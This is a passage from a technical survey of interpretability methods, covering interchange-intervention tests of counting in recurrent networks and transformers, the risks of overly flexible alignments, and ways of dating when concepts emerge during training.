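The target run has received three items and its state is [1, 3], so its coordinates are 3 and 1. The source run has received five items and its state is [3, 4], so its coordinates are 5 and 0. Replacing the target's count with the source's gives 5 and 1, and rotating back gives h′ = [2.2, 4.6]. The target run continues from h′ and receives the trigger. If the network uses this count, it should give five responses instead of three, and then the end marker.

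Neither 2.2 nor 4.6 occurs in either of the original states. Copying only h₁ from the source would have given a count of 4.2, and copying only h₂ would have given 3.8. When a network spreads a count over several neurons, copying one neuron at a time transfers only part of the count.

The researcher chooses how many ones D has, and training finds Q. Each training example uses a target run, a source run and a step from each. A program that represents the hypothesis, such as "count up, then down", makes the same exchange on its own variables, and its output is the correct continuation. The network continues from h′, and training adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, to make the correct continuation more probable. Grant and colleagues used 10,000 such examples for each variable, tried exchanging either 16 coordinates or half of the state, and kept the better result.

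They then scored Q on new pairs of runs. A trial succeeds only if the network predicts every remaining response and the end marker correctly. The share of successful trials is the interchange intervention accuracy. Because training searches for a Q that makes the exchanges work, a high score means only that some rotation lets the researcher control the network as the program predicts. The score has to be compared with what the same search achieves for other programs.

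### One count or two

Such exchanges would have different effects under the two candidate programs for the counting task. The first program keeps a phase and a single count, which goes up and then down, and the second keeps two counts.

Suppose the target run has received one item and the trigger and has given one response, so it should end next. The source run has received three items and no trigger. Under the first program, the target's count is zero and the source's is three, so exchanging the count should make the target give three more responses. Exchanging only the phase should make the target behave as if items were still arriving, with a count of zero. Under the second program, exchanging the item count should make the target give two more responses, because it has already given one.

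Grant and colleagues trained five GRUs and five LSTMs on each version of the task, mostly with 128 numbers in the hidden state. The networks they analysed were right on more than 99% of trials. A fifth of the test trials used the four quantities left out of training, so the networks must have got nearly all of those trials right.

In the version with three kinds of item and a separate response token, the first program fit much better. Exchanging its count succeeded on 95% of trials in the GRUs and 99% in the LSTMs, and exchanging its phase did about equally well. For the second program, exchanging the item count succeeded on 48% of trials in the GRUs and 54% in the LSTMs, and exchanging the response count did no better.

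The low scores on the test for two counts matter more than the high scores on the test for a single count, because a network that stored two tallies would also pass the single-count test. A rotation can pick out the direction that measures the difference between the tallies, and exchanging the component along that direction would set the number of responses remaining to the source's value. If the two tallies lay at right angles, such a network would also pass the two-count test, which these networks failed. When both runs are still receiving items, the two programs predict the same result, so a network with a single count matches both programs on those trials. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the second program was half right.

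One of the smaller networks shows why the rotation is needed. In an LSTM with a hidden state of 20 numbers, the activity of two neurons correlated so strongly with the count that a researcher looking at a graph might well have called them the counter. But when Grant and colleagues copied the activity of both from source to target, the interchange intervention accuracy was only 39.9%, and the errors were not consistently off by one. Exchanging a single direction spread across many neurons in the same network succeeded on 82.6% of trials. They found this direction with a more flexible alignment than a rotation, so the two figures are not an exact comparison of neurons with rotated coordinates, but copying the two neurons was clearly not enough to transfer the count.

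The states moved along that single direction in nearly equal steps as items arrived. They took one extra step forward at the trigger, moved back two steps at the first response, and then moved back one step at a time until the network ended the sequence. A probe for "items so far" would have missed the extra step unless the researcher had tested the probe at the trigger.

#### Errors that grow with the number

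In the GRUs with 128 numbers in their hidden state, exchanges succeeded less often when the counts were large and when the source and target counts were far apart. A variable in a computer program, by contrast, holds 17 as reliably as it holds 2. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count "graded" and "symbol-like", meaning that the network handles it partly as a quantity on a continuous scale. People's errors in many number tasks also depend on the size of the numbers and the distance between them.

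The cause could be either the network or the measurement. A network that counts to eighteen has to pass through two, so it gets more practice with small numbers. The pairs of runs used to train Q also contain more small counts than large ones, for the same reason. Grant and colleagues mention both imbalances but did not test them. Training Q again with every count equally common would help separate the two explanations.

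Small errors also make it harder to say which program a network follows. A program whose count became noisier as it grew would match these GRUs better than one with an exact count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses this kind of choice. If a program reproduces every error the network makes, then everything the network does is correct according to that program. A simpler program that fits slightly less well lets us say that the network miscounted, and it may predict new cases better.

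GRUs of many sizes could solve the task, but wider ones matched the first program more closely, in that exchanges of the count generally succeeded more often as the hidden state grew. Grant and colleagues speculate that, with more dimensions, the directions for two variables are more likely to lie at right angles, as a rotation requires. If so, a narrow network may use a count just as much as a wide one and still score lower, because its directions for count and phase overlap. Comparing widths alone cannot confirm this explanation.

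### Transformers that carried no running total

The transformers produced the same responses without keeping either kind of count. At each layer of a transformer, a position in the sequence can draw on what the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. To update a running total at step t, the network needs the total from step t − 1, which must already exist one layer lower. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer which updates a total in this way needs at least t layers to reach step t. Their transformers had two layers and handled up to 20 items, so they could not have been counting this way.

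They also tested this directly by replacing the entire state after the first layer, at a response token, with the state from another run. In a recurrent network, this would make the run continue like the one the state came from. The transformers continued as they would have without the replacement in 96.4% of trials, and in 94.9% when the network had been trained on sequences with filler tokens among the items. Attempts to exchange a running count with a rotation succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time.

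A third program fit them better. It gives each item a value of +1 and each response a value of −1, and recalculates the sum of all the values at every step. In one group of transformers, which could also solve the task partly from a token's position, exchanging the value of a single token produced the predicted behaviour in 80% of trials. The figure rose to 93.5% in networks trained with filler tokens, which break the link between position and count. In a one-layer transformer on a simplified version of the task, adding or removing the contribution of single tokens to the sum moved the end marker with 100% accuracy.

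It is risky to infer a mechanism from behaviour, because the GRUs and the transformers both match quantities from 1 to 20 but only the GRUs keep count.

### When the alignment is too flexible

The rotations worked less well when the same token served as both item and response. The latest token then doesn't indicate the phase, so the network has to store whether the trigger has appeared. The GRUs still solved the task, but using a rotation to exchange the count succeeded on only 37% of trials.

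Grant and colleagues therefore tried a more flexible alignment, which replaces Q with an invertible linear map from a broad class and adds a constant shift. Unlike a rotation, such a map can stretch the coordinate axes and tilt them away from right angles. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for the first program's single count and the second program's item count.

| Network and task | One count, rotation | Two counts, rotation | One count, linear map | Two counts, linear map |
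|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate response token | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| LSTM, separate response token | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| GRU, same token throughout | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, same token throughout | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

With the linear map, both programs exceeded 95% in three of the four rows, and the second reached 92% in the remaining row. A researcher who tested only one program, using only the linear map, would have reported a near-perfect match whichever program they chose.

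For example, suppose a network uses only one number, c, the count of responses still owed. Its state also contains r, the count of responses already given, but the network doesn't use it. The target run has received three items and given one response, so c is 2 and r is 1. The source run has received five items and given two responses, so c is 3 and r is 2. A linear map can define "total items" as c + r and keep r as the second coordinate. Replacing the target's total with the source's sets the total to 5 and leaves r at 1, so c becomes 4. The network then gives four more responses, as would a program that keeps separate counts of total items and responses given, even though the network never uses a total.

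A rotation would fail this test because it has to read and write along the same direction. To raise c + r from 3 to 5, it adds 1 to both numbers, so c becomes 3 and the network stops one response too early. Grant and colleagues similarly explain their result by noting that the single count is the difference between the other two, and that a linear map can express one variable in terms of the others. They don't conclude that the GRUs in the third row have a separate count and phase as the GRUs in the first row do.

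They also checked whether the linear map would fit just any program. Plots of one GRU from the third row suggested a different method. As items arrived, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of items. The corresponding program adds 1 per item, resets to zero at the trigger, and then adds 20/n per response, where n is the number of items, until it reaches 20. With seven items, each response adds about 2.9, so the total reaches 20 at the seventh response.

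This program solves the task, but the linear map reached only 72.2% for it in a GRU with a separate response token and 89.4% in one with the same token throughout. So the linear map does not make every program fit. But 89.4% is high for a negative control, and plots of that GRU had inspired the program. The program may capture part of what that GRU does.

#### Joining two unrelated directions

The problem can also arise when two programs are less closely related than these. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output. If the states lie in tight enough groups compared with their distance from the point where the output changes, some invertible linear map combines the two directions into a single "variable" that passes the exchange test. The directions can be unrelated in the network's own computation.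 The paper also proves a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

In one of its experiments, the invented rule is that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The language model, Pythia, had learned English, which has no such rule. Yet after training an alignment, the researchers could exchange "gender" between two sentences and change the number of the verb. The alignment was a rotation followed by a free linear map on two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a plain rotation. Exchanges with a plain rotation had a weaker effect.

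A second experiment tested a plausible concept, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The same kind of alignment found a "carry" variable in the language model Llama 3.1, and exchanging it raised or lowered the answer by ten, for instance from 91 to 81. Further tests showed that the variable was made of two unrelated directions, so the successful exchanges were not evidence that the model represents the carry. The model may still represent it, perhaps nonlinearly.

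#### The non-linear case and the replies to it

Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless if the alignment can be arbitrarily flexible. Their proof mainly assumes that the state retains all the information about the input and that each possible output has a state that produces it. Under these conditions, the alignment can recover the input from the state, compute what the program would do after the exchange, and set the network to a state that makes it do the same.

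The experiments came surprisingly close to this limit. One task was to decide whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear alignments, the intermediate variables seemed to become hard to find by the third layer of a small network. With non-linear alignments, this difference between layers disappeared, so it had depended on the choice of alignment. A flexible alignment achieved over 80% on small networks with random weights. Non-linear alignments also worked on language models too small to have learned the task that the program describes.

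However, the alignments generalised poorly. The language models had to complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. The proof guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. An alignment that captures how the network represents a variable should work for new names, but one that has memorised how to produce the right answers might not.

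Geiger and colleagues defend the general approach, in which a network implements a program if interventions on the two have matching effects. They accept that any such claim depends on which ways of redescribing the network one allows. In their example, a circuit compares two pairs of inputs. It stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. One can work out the missing value from the two stored ones, so with a suitable redescription the circuit counts as comparing each pair separately and then comparing the results. But an experimenter may have to rewire the circuit to change one comparison without changing the other, because overwriting a stored value is not enough.

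They argue that which redescriptions are acceptable should depend on what the explanation is for, and that such questions are best settled by looking at generalisation and prediction. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the theorem, because it sets no limit on flexibility in advance. It does suggest a practical test, which is whether an alignment fitted to some situations predicts what the network does in others.

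A researcher could easily run that test on a counting network by training Q only on exchanges between counts up to ten and then exchanging counts of 15 and 18. Grant and colleagues used new pairs for scoring, but these covered the same range of quantities as the training pairs. Apart from the graded errors at large numbers, the new exchanges should work if the count lies on one continuous scale, but they would probably fail if Q had learned a collection of separate edits.

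### Restrictions and controls

The researcher should decide how flexible the alignment may be before comparing the scores. If a rotation fails, it is reasonable to try a general linear map, since the directions in which a network stores its variables may not be perpendicular. But each increase in flexibility also raises the scores that wrong programs and untrained networks can reach. A 99% score is strong evidence if a rival program scores 48%, but weak evidence if the rival scores 97%. The researcher should therefore report the gap between the proposed program's score and those of the controls, measured with the same kind of alignment and the same number of exchanged coordinates.

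A separate check is to remove the directions that the alignment found. If the network uses them, this should do more harm than removing the same number of random directions. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the carry variable in Llama, which answered 99.1% of the addition problems correctly before anything was removed. Its accuracy was 98.8% without the two directions that supposedly held the carry, and averaged 99.12% over ten trials without two random directions. Losing the ability to carry would ruin about half of all two-digit sums, far more than the 0.3-point drop they found. They caution that networks can compensate for a missing part, so the test gives strong evidence, but not proof, that a direction is unused.

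The same paper plots where the network's ordinary states lie among the possible edited ones. The researchers moved states to every position on the plane that the alignment found and recorded the output at each. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the states of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the invented gender rule, masculine and feminine subjects were clearly separated, but along a line that did not cross from one output region to the other. The exchange had turned a difference in one direction into a movement in another. Anyone who has found a supposed concept direction can run the same check without further training.

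#### States the network would never reach

Many exchanges create states that would never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1, with one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top. Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations* proves that some exchange will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the exchanged coordinates. It also found that in language models, states edited by three common methods, including distributed alignment search, differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

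The result of an exchange is still valid if the edited state is unusual only in ways that don't affect the rest of the network. Some experiments require an unusual state. To find out whether the count or the number of elapsed steps controls the responses, a researcher has to set the count to five in a run that has lasted only three steps, which never happens in a natural run.

An edit is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is otherwise inactive, like the third unit in the example with classes A and B. Such an edit may also have effects that the first test misses. The paper extends that example by adding a second layer that receives a signal about the context. When the signal is below 0.75, the edited state gives the answer A, as intended. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the edited state gives a third answer, C, which the signal alone never produces below 1. Someone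 who tested only signals below 0.75 would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked completely.

As a precaution, researchers can compare an edited state with natural states that have the same values. For example, if they insert a count of five into the state from a run that ended with a particular kind of item, they can collect runs that actually contained five items and ended with that kind, then measure how far the edited state is from the states in those runs. The same paper uses this comparison as a penalty during training, which pulls each edited state towards the average of the matching natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, a mild penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

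In a small artificial test with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 99.7% to 99.9%, so it had given hardly any indication that the states were unnatural. When the researchers applied each alignment to a set of classes with different spacing, the alignments that stayed closer to natural states did better. The researchers acknowledge that being close to natural states does not rule out a hidden route, so it is still worth repeating an exchange in different contexts. In the counting network, that means making the exchange early and late in the sequence, before and after the trigger, and following each run until it ends.

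## Dating the appearance of a concept during training

To find out when a concept appeared, a researcher saves checkpoints during training and runs the same tests on each. The researcher plots the scores against training time, with separate curves for how readable the concept is, how abstract it is, and how much the network uses it, then compares these curves with the network's performance on the task.

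### Repeating the tests at each checkpoint

Checkpoints should be closest together where the network changes fastest, which is usually early in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 of the 154 published checkpoints of the language model Pythia. Twenty of the 32 came from the first 10,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps.

The researcher should train a new probe at each checkpoint, because a concept's direction can move. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed changed direction sharply around step 1,000, leaving their earlier and later directions nearly at right angles. A probe trained on the finished network would miss any earlier form of a feature and date its appearance too late, but it can still show when the network settled on its final representation of the concept.

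The untrained network is a natural baseline. In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) trained small transformers on artificial sentences and probed them for semantic roles, such as who performs an action. Probes on untrained networks performed at or slightly above chance, so the later improvement must have come from training. The random-label control also needs to be repeated at every checkpoint, because a probe's opportunity to memorise can change during training.

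The date at which a concept appears may differ from one training run to another. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) measured how long small language models took to extend a grammatical pattern from familiar phrases to unfamiliar ones. For one type of subject-verb agreement, the delay was 300 steps in one run and 900 in another that differed only in its random seed.

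### Before, with or after the skill

When a concept becomes readable before the network can do the task, the later parts of the network may not use it yet, or the performance measure may be too coarse to detect a weak skill. Intervening at the early checkpoint can help distinguish these explanations. If swapping the concept's value for another already shifts the output probabilities in the predicted direction, the network has begun to use the concept.

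Muckatira and colleagues found two quite different relationships between how well a grammatical distinction could be read from a model's states and how well the same model performed on it. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. At each checkpoint, they averaged the difference between the states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then checked whether the resulting direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in other pairs.

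For irregular past participles ("the mushroom went bad" against "gone bad"), the direction separated the sentences well above chance very early, while the models' accuracy was still modest. For agreement in pairs like "The students perform" and "The student perform", separation stayed close to chance even after accuracy passed 80%. The main analysis read the state at the last word of the sentence, but the model uses the subject's number to predict the verb and may not keep it until then. Separation near chance can therefore result from reading the state at the wrong word.

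If the representation strengthens as the skill improves, the network may well be using the concept. In Grant and colleagues' counting networks, count exchanges became more successful as task accuracy rose. But many things about a network improve over the same period of training, so matching curves are weak evidence on their own. The evidence would be more convincing if, across many runs, the networks that learned the task late also formed the representation late.

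A representation that appears after the skill cannot have produced the skill initially. The network may have first relied on memorised answers or a cruder cue, and replaced them later. Alternatively, it may already have had the concept in a form that the probe could not detect.

### Gradual change that looks sudden

A performance curve can jump suddenly even if the network changes gradually. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole sequence then succeeds with probability p²⁰.

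| Accuracy on each step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all 20 steps | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The rate of complete success stays near zero while per-step accuracy climbs to 0.80, then rises steeply from 12% to 82% as per-step accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99. A researcher who plots only complete successes will see this steep rise, even though per-step accuracy may have risen smoothly throughout.

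Interchange intervention accuracy is all-or-nothing, since a trial counts as correct only if the network gets every remaining response and the end marker right. If task accuracy is also all-or-nothing, the scoring alone can make both curves jump at the same time. The probability the network assigns to each correct response is better for dating the concept because it shows partial progress.

A threshold can also create an apparent delay between two curves that rise over the same period. Suppose accuracy on two sets of examples starts at 50% and rises in a straight line for 1,000 steps, reaching 100% on one set and 85% on the other. A researcher who defined onset as 80% accuracy would date the first to step 600 and the second to about step 857, and would report a delay of about 257 steps.

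Muckatira and colleagues used this definition of onset. They sorted BLiMP pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "Paula references", appeared word for word in the training text. Pairs with familiar phrases generally reached 80% 100 to 900 steps before the others. This held for five of the six grammatical patterns that met their selection criteria, and they dropped the sixth from the main analysis because it showed no delay.

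Two checks support their result. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced delays this long. The researchers also measured the difference in log-probability between the two sentences of each pair, which has no threshold. For most patterns, it rose over the same period as accuracy. However, phrases that don't occur in the training text probably contain rarer words than phrases that do, and random splits don't control for this, so the delay may partly reflect how long the models took to learn rarer words.

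### From a table of answers to a finite procedure

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed a recurrent network change suddenly during training, even on a continuous measure. The task, called streaming parity, is to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The network had 100 units and trained on every string of up to ten digits. Although training did not reward it for handling longer strings, it learned to solve strings of up to 10,000 digits.

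After each pass through the training data, the researchers converted the network into a finite automaton. Unlike clustering methods, this conversion did not require them to choose the number of states. They gave each string its own state, then merged two states only if their strings left the network with the same hidden state. Merging them loses nothing because the network responds identically to any input that follows.

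At the start of training, the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string. A full tree for strings of up to ten binary digits has 2,047 states. It works as a table of memorised answers and has no rule for an eleventh digit. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and branches looped back to existing states. Once every state had a next state for both digits, the automaton was finite and could process strings of any length.

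The table already gives the right answers without any merging. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that the merging happens because the network's functions are smooth. Suppose two strings require the same output and their hidden states are close together, but only one state gives the right answer so far. Moving the other state closer to it also moves its output towards the right answer, so training can reduce the error by bringing the states together.

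They modelled one such pair of states and derived when the distance between them shrinks to zero. The two strings must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and the following must also hold:

C < N · G^(n − m)

N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor, below 1, by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between states, and it depends on the size of the initial weights. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. The condition is easier to meet with more data, smaller initial weights and, for a given N, longer strings.

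The experiments matched these predictions. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had identical future outputs, and merging began only above a certain string length. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, every network fitted its training data, but a sharp boundary separated the networks that performed at chance on strings of 100 digits from those that were perfect. The successful network kept more states than it needed, and a standard algorithm for removing duplicates reduced them to two, "even" and "odd".

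The error dropped at the same time for all the string lengths that van Rossem and Saxe tested, so the sudden improvement on long strings is hard to explain as an artefact of scoring. If reliability on each digit had risen gradually, short strings would have improved well before long ones. Half of ten-digit strings are free of errors when each step succeeds with probability 0.933, but for 1,000-digit strings that probability must reach 0.9993. The number of states is a less reliable sign of suddenness. In the simplest version of their model, the distance between two merging states shrinks exponentially, so a researcher has to choose a tolerance for counting them as one.

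The appearance of parity in this network can therefore be dated to at least two points in training. A probe could read parity from the hidden state during the tree phase, since the network's own output function already did so for the training strings. The code became abstract only when states merged and strings of quite different lengths and contents began to lead to the same state. Testing the probe on much longer strings than it was trained on would have distinguished the two stages.

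The theory may also explain why the tree comes first. If the network learns the states of two strings at different speeds, one moves ahead of the other, and the distance between them grows before it shrinks. The theory leaves out noise, regularisation, and interactions among more than two states, but van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour in other tasks generated from random automata. They did not find the same merging in the hidden states of a one-layer transformer learning modular subtraction, though a similar pattern appeared in its attention weights. They also caution that an automaton may be an incomplete description when the data are continuous.

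### How concept directions line up

A concept such as shape can also become abstract gradually. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives how this happens in networks without recurrence. Its abstraction score α is the parallelism score for shape, which compares the change in representation from circle to square among red objects with the same change among blue ones.

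The theory separates a part of the representation that changes with shape in the same way for both colours from an interaction part, whose effect reverses when the colour changes. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then:

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In a linear network with one hidden layer, training eventually brings ν to a value that depends only on the data:

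final ν = √(ν of inputs × ν of targets)

Suppose ν is 0.25 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, the outputs that the network has to learn. The abstraction score is then 0.60 for the inputs and 0.92 for the targets. The hidden layer's final ν is √(0.25 × 0.04), or 0.1, which gives it a final score of 0.82. If the targets are clean labels for shape and colour, their ν is zero and the hidden layer's score reaches 1, in line with the proof by Wang and colleagues.

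Depth gives the targets more weight. In this example, the last layer ends at 0.88 with three hidden layers instead of one. Depth raises the score only when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and lowers it when they are less abstract.

The scale of the initial weights affects how α changes during training, but not its final value. With small initial weights, the shape part grows much faster than the interaction part at first, and α rises close to 1. The interaction part later catches up, and α falls back to its final value. The smaller the initial weights, the longer α stays near 1, so training may well stop before α falls. With very large initial weights, α hardly exceeds its final value. These results assume that shape is stronger than the interaction in the inputs and targets combined, and that α starts below its final value.

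The last checkpoint may therefore be less abstract than one from the middle of training, and a falling score does not mean anything has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks, which behaved broadly as predicted. Smaller initial weights gave a higher maximum score, and deeper networks gave a higher final score.

Most networks pass their weighted sums through a nonlinear function, and this weakens abstraction. For two common types of function and a very wide hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that:

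α after the function = A × α before it, where A is between 0 and 1

The idea was tested in the language model Gemma 4 with 18 concepts that involved pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Replacing the nonlinear function in the block just before the measured states with the identity function improved the abstraction score for all 18 concepts. Linear probes generalised as well or better for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

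With the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, the inputs affect training more and the targets less than in a linear network. As a result, α can be below 1 even when the targets are perfectly clean. In the extreme case where the interaction dominates the inputs, the theory gives α = −1.

None of this theory covers recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. In a simple recurrent network, the hidden state is the output of a nonlinear function, so it would be worth also measuring abstraction in the weighted sums that enter the function, though the proof does not guarantee what those measurements would show.

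### Following features through language-model training

So far, the researcher has had to know which concept to look for. A crosscoder extends the idea of a sparse dictionary to several checkpoints at once, so it can also track features that nobody has named in advance. It approximates the state at checkpoint c as:

h(c) ≈ b(c) + a(1)·d(1, c) + … + a(M)·d(M, c)

The strengths a(i) are the same at every checkpoint, while each feature's direction d(i, c) can turn, lengthen or shrink. Training penalises strong features, so a direction shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help reconstruct the state. The direction's length at a checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

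Ge and colleagues checked this indicator by training a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using length as a measure of readability, but because the labels came from the crosscoder itself, it does not show that the feature corresponds to a concept.

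In one study, some features existed in the untrained network and mostly faded later. Most others began to form around training step 1,000. Before then, the model's error had fallen quickly as it learned how often words occur and which words follow which. Some later features appeared abruptly and others grew slowly, so the pace of concept formation varied even within one model.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation across 100 sampled features was only 0.31, and the complexity grades came from another language model. Clearer evidence comes from feature types that simple rules can identify. Features that respond to the previous token formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a token has occurred before and help predict what followed it last time, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

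Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected performance on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only a similar number largely preserved it. Features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than those that mark the end of the intervening phrase, and the features that contributed most changed as training went on.

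One limitation is that the crosscoder uses all the checkpoints together to determine whether and how strongly a feature is active, and the result applies to every checkpoint. If a model first applied a concept too broadly and then narrowed it, the crosscoder would have to split the concept into several features or blur the change. Ge and colleagues saw some splitting among highly active features, though they describe it as rare.

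Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, dated when features matter to a task, and not only when they are present. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if a feature were set to zero, then compared this effect across three checkpoints:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints)

In a Pythia model with a billion weights, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text. It then stayed stable up to 286 billion, but the features it relied on kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, important features included detectors for particular word endings, such as "-ans". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that describe people. For a feature that detects prepositions, the shares of its effect at 1, 4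 and 286 billion tokens were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all of its effect came long after the model had acquired the skill.

Giving one date for the model's concept of a plural subject would be misleading on this evidence, because the model could choose the right verb before it had the more general features it later relied on. The multilingual model BLOOM changed in a similar way. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, its accuracy on number agreement hardly changed, but it came to share more of its important features across languages written in Latin script.

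The shares use absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both. A share of 0.99 also doesn't indicate how large the effect is, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected features with large effects. They estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. They acknowledge that the conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

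### How much of the state the behaviour needs

Crosscoders learn features by reconstructing states, but an accurate reconstruction may preserve a lot of information that the network doesn't use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured the difference between what is preserved and what is used in seven language models, at eight checkpoints and six layers of each. They split the states into components by four standard methods, used a mask to give each component a weight between 0 and 1, and ran the rest of the network on the masked state.

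They chose each mask to preserve one target while keeping the total weight small. The first target was the state itself. The second was what a trained linear translator could pass from the state to the model's own output layer, which is close to ordinary probing. The third was the model's actual predictions. The table gives the typical results.

| What the mask preserves | Components kept | Change in predictions, relative to the model's loss | Drop in accuracy | Reconstruction error |
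|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| What the translator can read | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.47 points | 0.270 |
| The model's behaviour | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

Replacing every state with the average state would give an error of 1. By that standard, the masks chosen for behaviour lost nearly all the variation between states, yet the predictions barely changed. Most of that variation must have had little effect on the output, at least for the one prediction per text the researchers tested. A checkpoint curve based on reconstruction, or even on probing, could therefore track changes that hardly affect what the model does.

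The 6.6% figure comes from adding up fractional weights, so it is not a count of the concepts a model needs, and it depends on how heavily the procedure penalises the total. Bernas and colleagues used the same penalty for all the targets, although errors in a state and changes in predictions are on different scales, so another penalty could have given a different gap. The components also have no names, and masking may produce a state that the network would never reach by itself.

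Bernas and colleagues warn against treating their curves as onset dates, because they set no threshold for sufficiency and did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. The curves also differed between models. In the Pythia models, masking tended to change the predictions more at later checkpoints, but in one of the EuroBERT models it changed them less.

### Causal emergence as a signal of generalisation

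It would be convenient to have a single number, computed from the hidden states alone, that showed when a network had begun to generalise. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a measure of causal emergence for this purpose. It compares how well a summary of the network predicts its own future with how well the individual units predict it:

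Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − [I(Y₁(t); V(t+1)) + … + I(Y_N(t); V(t+1))]

V is the summary, Y₁ to Y_N are the units, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a flock of birds, for example, the summary could be the position of the flock's centre, which predicts the flock's path better than the position of any one bird does.

Their network had 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights. Training adjusted only a narrow layer after those units and the output weights after that layer. The task was to predict the next value of a ten-number signal, which the researchers made by rotating the path of a three-dimensional system, such as the Lorenz model of convection, into ten dimensions. V was a three-number summary of the narrow layer. The network could predict rotations and systems it had not trained on, whereas without the narrow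 layer it fitted the training data but generalised poorly.

As the prediction error fell steadily, Ψ first dropped and then rose. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the turn as a switch from memorising to generalising and compare it to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Their follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), makes that comparison doubtful. The error on unseen rotations and unseen systems fell steadily from the start of training, alongside the training error, so the turn in Ψ could not mark the end of a long delay before generalisation.

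The follow-up shows that the later rise in Ψ depends on the task. The researchers trained control networks to predict values in a scrambled order or from an unrelated sequence. In these networks, Ψ dropped early but did not recover, and by the end of training it had gained about 115 nats less than in networks trained on the real task (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The early drop is therefore weak evidence of learning the task, while the later rise appears only when there is a pattern over time to learn.

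The same study measured how much information the narrow layer's representation carries about the settings of the random network beneath it. Across networks with 100 different settings, half of the decline in this information was complete by about epoch 8, whereas Ψ did not reach half of its rise until about epoch 40. Much of the early decline also occurred in the control networks. A representation can therefore become less dependent on the details of the network before it captures much of the task's structure, and part of this change can occur even if it never captures that structure.

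Ψ has further problems as a general signal. A positive value is enough to show causal emergence, but Ψ was negative throughout the follow-up. With 500 units, the sum counts the same information many times. If the summary carried 5 nats about its future and each unit carried 0.1, Ψ would be 5 − 50, or −45. The follow-up corrects for information shared by pairs of units, but not for information shared by larger groups, so only changes in Ψ within one setting are informative. In the original study, harder versions of the task produced higher values of Ψ and larger prediction errors, so a high value does not identify the network that predicts best.

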